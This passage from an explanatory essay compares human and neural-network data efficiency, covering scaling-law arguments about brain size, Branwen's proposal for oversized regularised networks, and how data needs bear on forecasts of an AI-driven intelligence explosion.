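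Cannell concluded that the human brain is already too large for the amount of data a person takes in over a lifetime. He was replying to the suggestion that people could become much more intelligent if brains no longer had to fit through the birth canal. He added that whales and elephants face few limits on brain size, yet their neuron and synapse counts levelled off within about a factor of ten of ours.

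A reader objected that DeepMind had fitted the rule to one family of networks trained in one way, so it need not hold for brains. The reader also doubted that anyone could convert synapses to parameters, or lifetimes to tokens, to within a factor of ten. Even if the rule did apply, a larger brain could still help, because the rule would only mean that extra computation was better used on more data than on greater size.

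However, DeepMind's full formula implies that extra synapses bring very little benefit. At one token per second, tripling the number of synapses would reduce the loss above its minimum by about 0.1%, while tripling the data would reduce it by 26%. Even at 1,000 tokens per second, the reduction from tripling synapses would be below 1%. Yet the sibling and genetic studies suggest that much smaller differences in brain size have a real but modest effect on intelligence. Unless tiny reductions in loss bring large gains in ability, the formula describes brains poorly under these conversions.

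The trade-off between size and data is also different for animals than for artificial networks. Doubling a network's size increases its training cost by the same amount as doubling its data. For an animal, a larger brain needs more food, but a childhood twice as long greatly increases the risk of dying before reproducing. Natural selection could therefore favour a brain that was large for the amount of data it learned from, even if brains and transformers followed the same scaling law.

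Kim and colleagues' results also weaken Cannell's argument, because their regularised networks kept improving as their size increased, up to 140 times what the Chinchilla rule recommends. But if each waking second counted as one token, the brain would be about 45,000 times further from the rule than their most extreme network, so their experiment provides little evidence about whether the trend continues that far.

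### Branwen's oversized networks

Branwen proposes that the brain learns so well from little data because of its excess size. He starts from grokking, which can occur when a small network learns arithmetic. The network may first memorise all its examples but fail on new ones. After much more training, it sometimes learns a general method that also works on new problems. Regularisation makes this more likely because it makes memorised answers harder to keep.

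Branwen suggests that current language models converge too soon on a mixture of memorised facts and shortcuts. A network with far more parameters than its data seem to justify would have more routes to a general solution. High learning rates would push it away from poor solutions, and lower rates would then let it improve a promising one. He calls this process catapulting and suggests repeating it many times on a small, varied collection of text.

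The proposal would explain why people forget most of what they read and why children develop in stages. If the proposal is right, a catapulted network should memorise less and do worse on tests of factual knowledge, but solve more of the hard problems on which other models fail. It should also resist adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that fool a network but not a person.

Branwen would test for a change in the exponent by training small networks on arithmetic with different schedules and scoring them only on the hardest 0.1% of problems. An average score could hide the effect, because a network that had memorised many easy answers might look better at first. He would look for catapulted networks that started behind on the hard problems but improved faster with scale.

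Nobody seems to have tested the full proposal. Branwen says there is essentially no research on language models with more than 10 trillion parameters, or on repeatedly raising and lowering the learning rate in large ones. The computation looks feasible. Training a network of 100 trillion parameters on ten passes over 100 million words would take about 8 × 10^23 operations, or around 4% of the estimated total for GPT-4. But storing so many parameters would be difficult, and finding settings that work might take many such runs.

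Kim and colleagues' experiments are the closest partial test, and Branwen cites them as consistent with his view. They support the claim that strong regularisation can help large networks learn more from little data, but not that it changes the data exponent, which stayed the same. However, the experiments used an ordinary learning-rate schedule and measured average loss on web text, so they could have missed the effect he predicts.

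A failed test would be hard to interpret. Branwen expects catapulted networks to look bad until late in training, so someone could always attribute a poor result to stopping too early. The arithmetic experiment would be more convincing if the researchers decided in advance how long to train and how large a change in the exponent would count as success.

### What would close the gap

If people learn efficiently because they use a different algorithm, as Byrnes believes, a machine might need that algorithm or an equally good one. The brain-like learning rules tested so far do not learn better than backpropagation, so this explanation depends on a rule nobody has found. If the main cause is the ratio of network size to data, much less similarity is needed, because engineers could enlarge and regularise the networks they already have. If the cause is richer data, a machine would need experience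 more like a child's but could keep its present learning rule.

These causes could also combine. In experiments so far, regularisation and averaging have reduced the data needed severalfold, and design changes have reduced it perhaps tenfold or more on a grammar test, but child-like text has given no consistent gain. No experiment has shown a better data exponent, and most of the gap remains unexplained. Nobody has measured a comparable curve for people, so there is no evidence that they improve faster with additional data than networks do.

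The gap also matters to forecasts of AI progress. Forethought considers whether a shortage of data would prevent a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems automate AI research and improve their successors at an accelerating rate. A common objection is that AI would need millions of examples of every job before it could automate the economy. Forethought replies that automated researchers could first invent a learning algorithm that needs far less data. If 1,000 people in each occupation then recorded their work for four months, AI systems could learn from more than 300 years of experience in each.

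Forethought treats people as proof that such an algorithm is possible, and argues that learning algorithms transfer between subjects much better than trained networks do. For example, AlphaZero used one algorithm to master both chess and Go, although a network trained on chess could not play Go. This is plausible, but people prove that an efficient algorithm is possible only to the extent that their advantage comes from their algorithm. If much of that advantage comes from rich experience, a system learning inside a data centre might not be able to copy it.

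Forethought does expect data to slow progress in some ways. Today's models learn about transformers from a great deal of human writing, and no such writing would exist for a method that an AI had just invented. Training data would also become harder to improve once AI systems surpassed the experts who now supply it. Forethought would be surprised if these problems made the explosion take more than twice as long, because it expects them to slow each stage without stopping progress from accelerating.

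One reader suggested that the need for data could matter earlier. To keep choosing good experiments as a field changes, a researcher has to learn to judge new methods from only a few results. If AI systems can't do that until they learn from data about as efficiently as people, an accelerating explosion might not begin before then.
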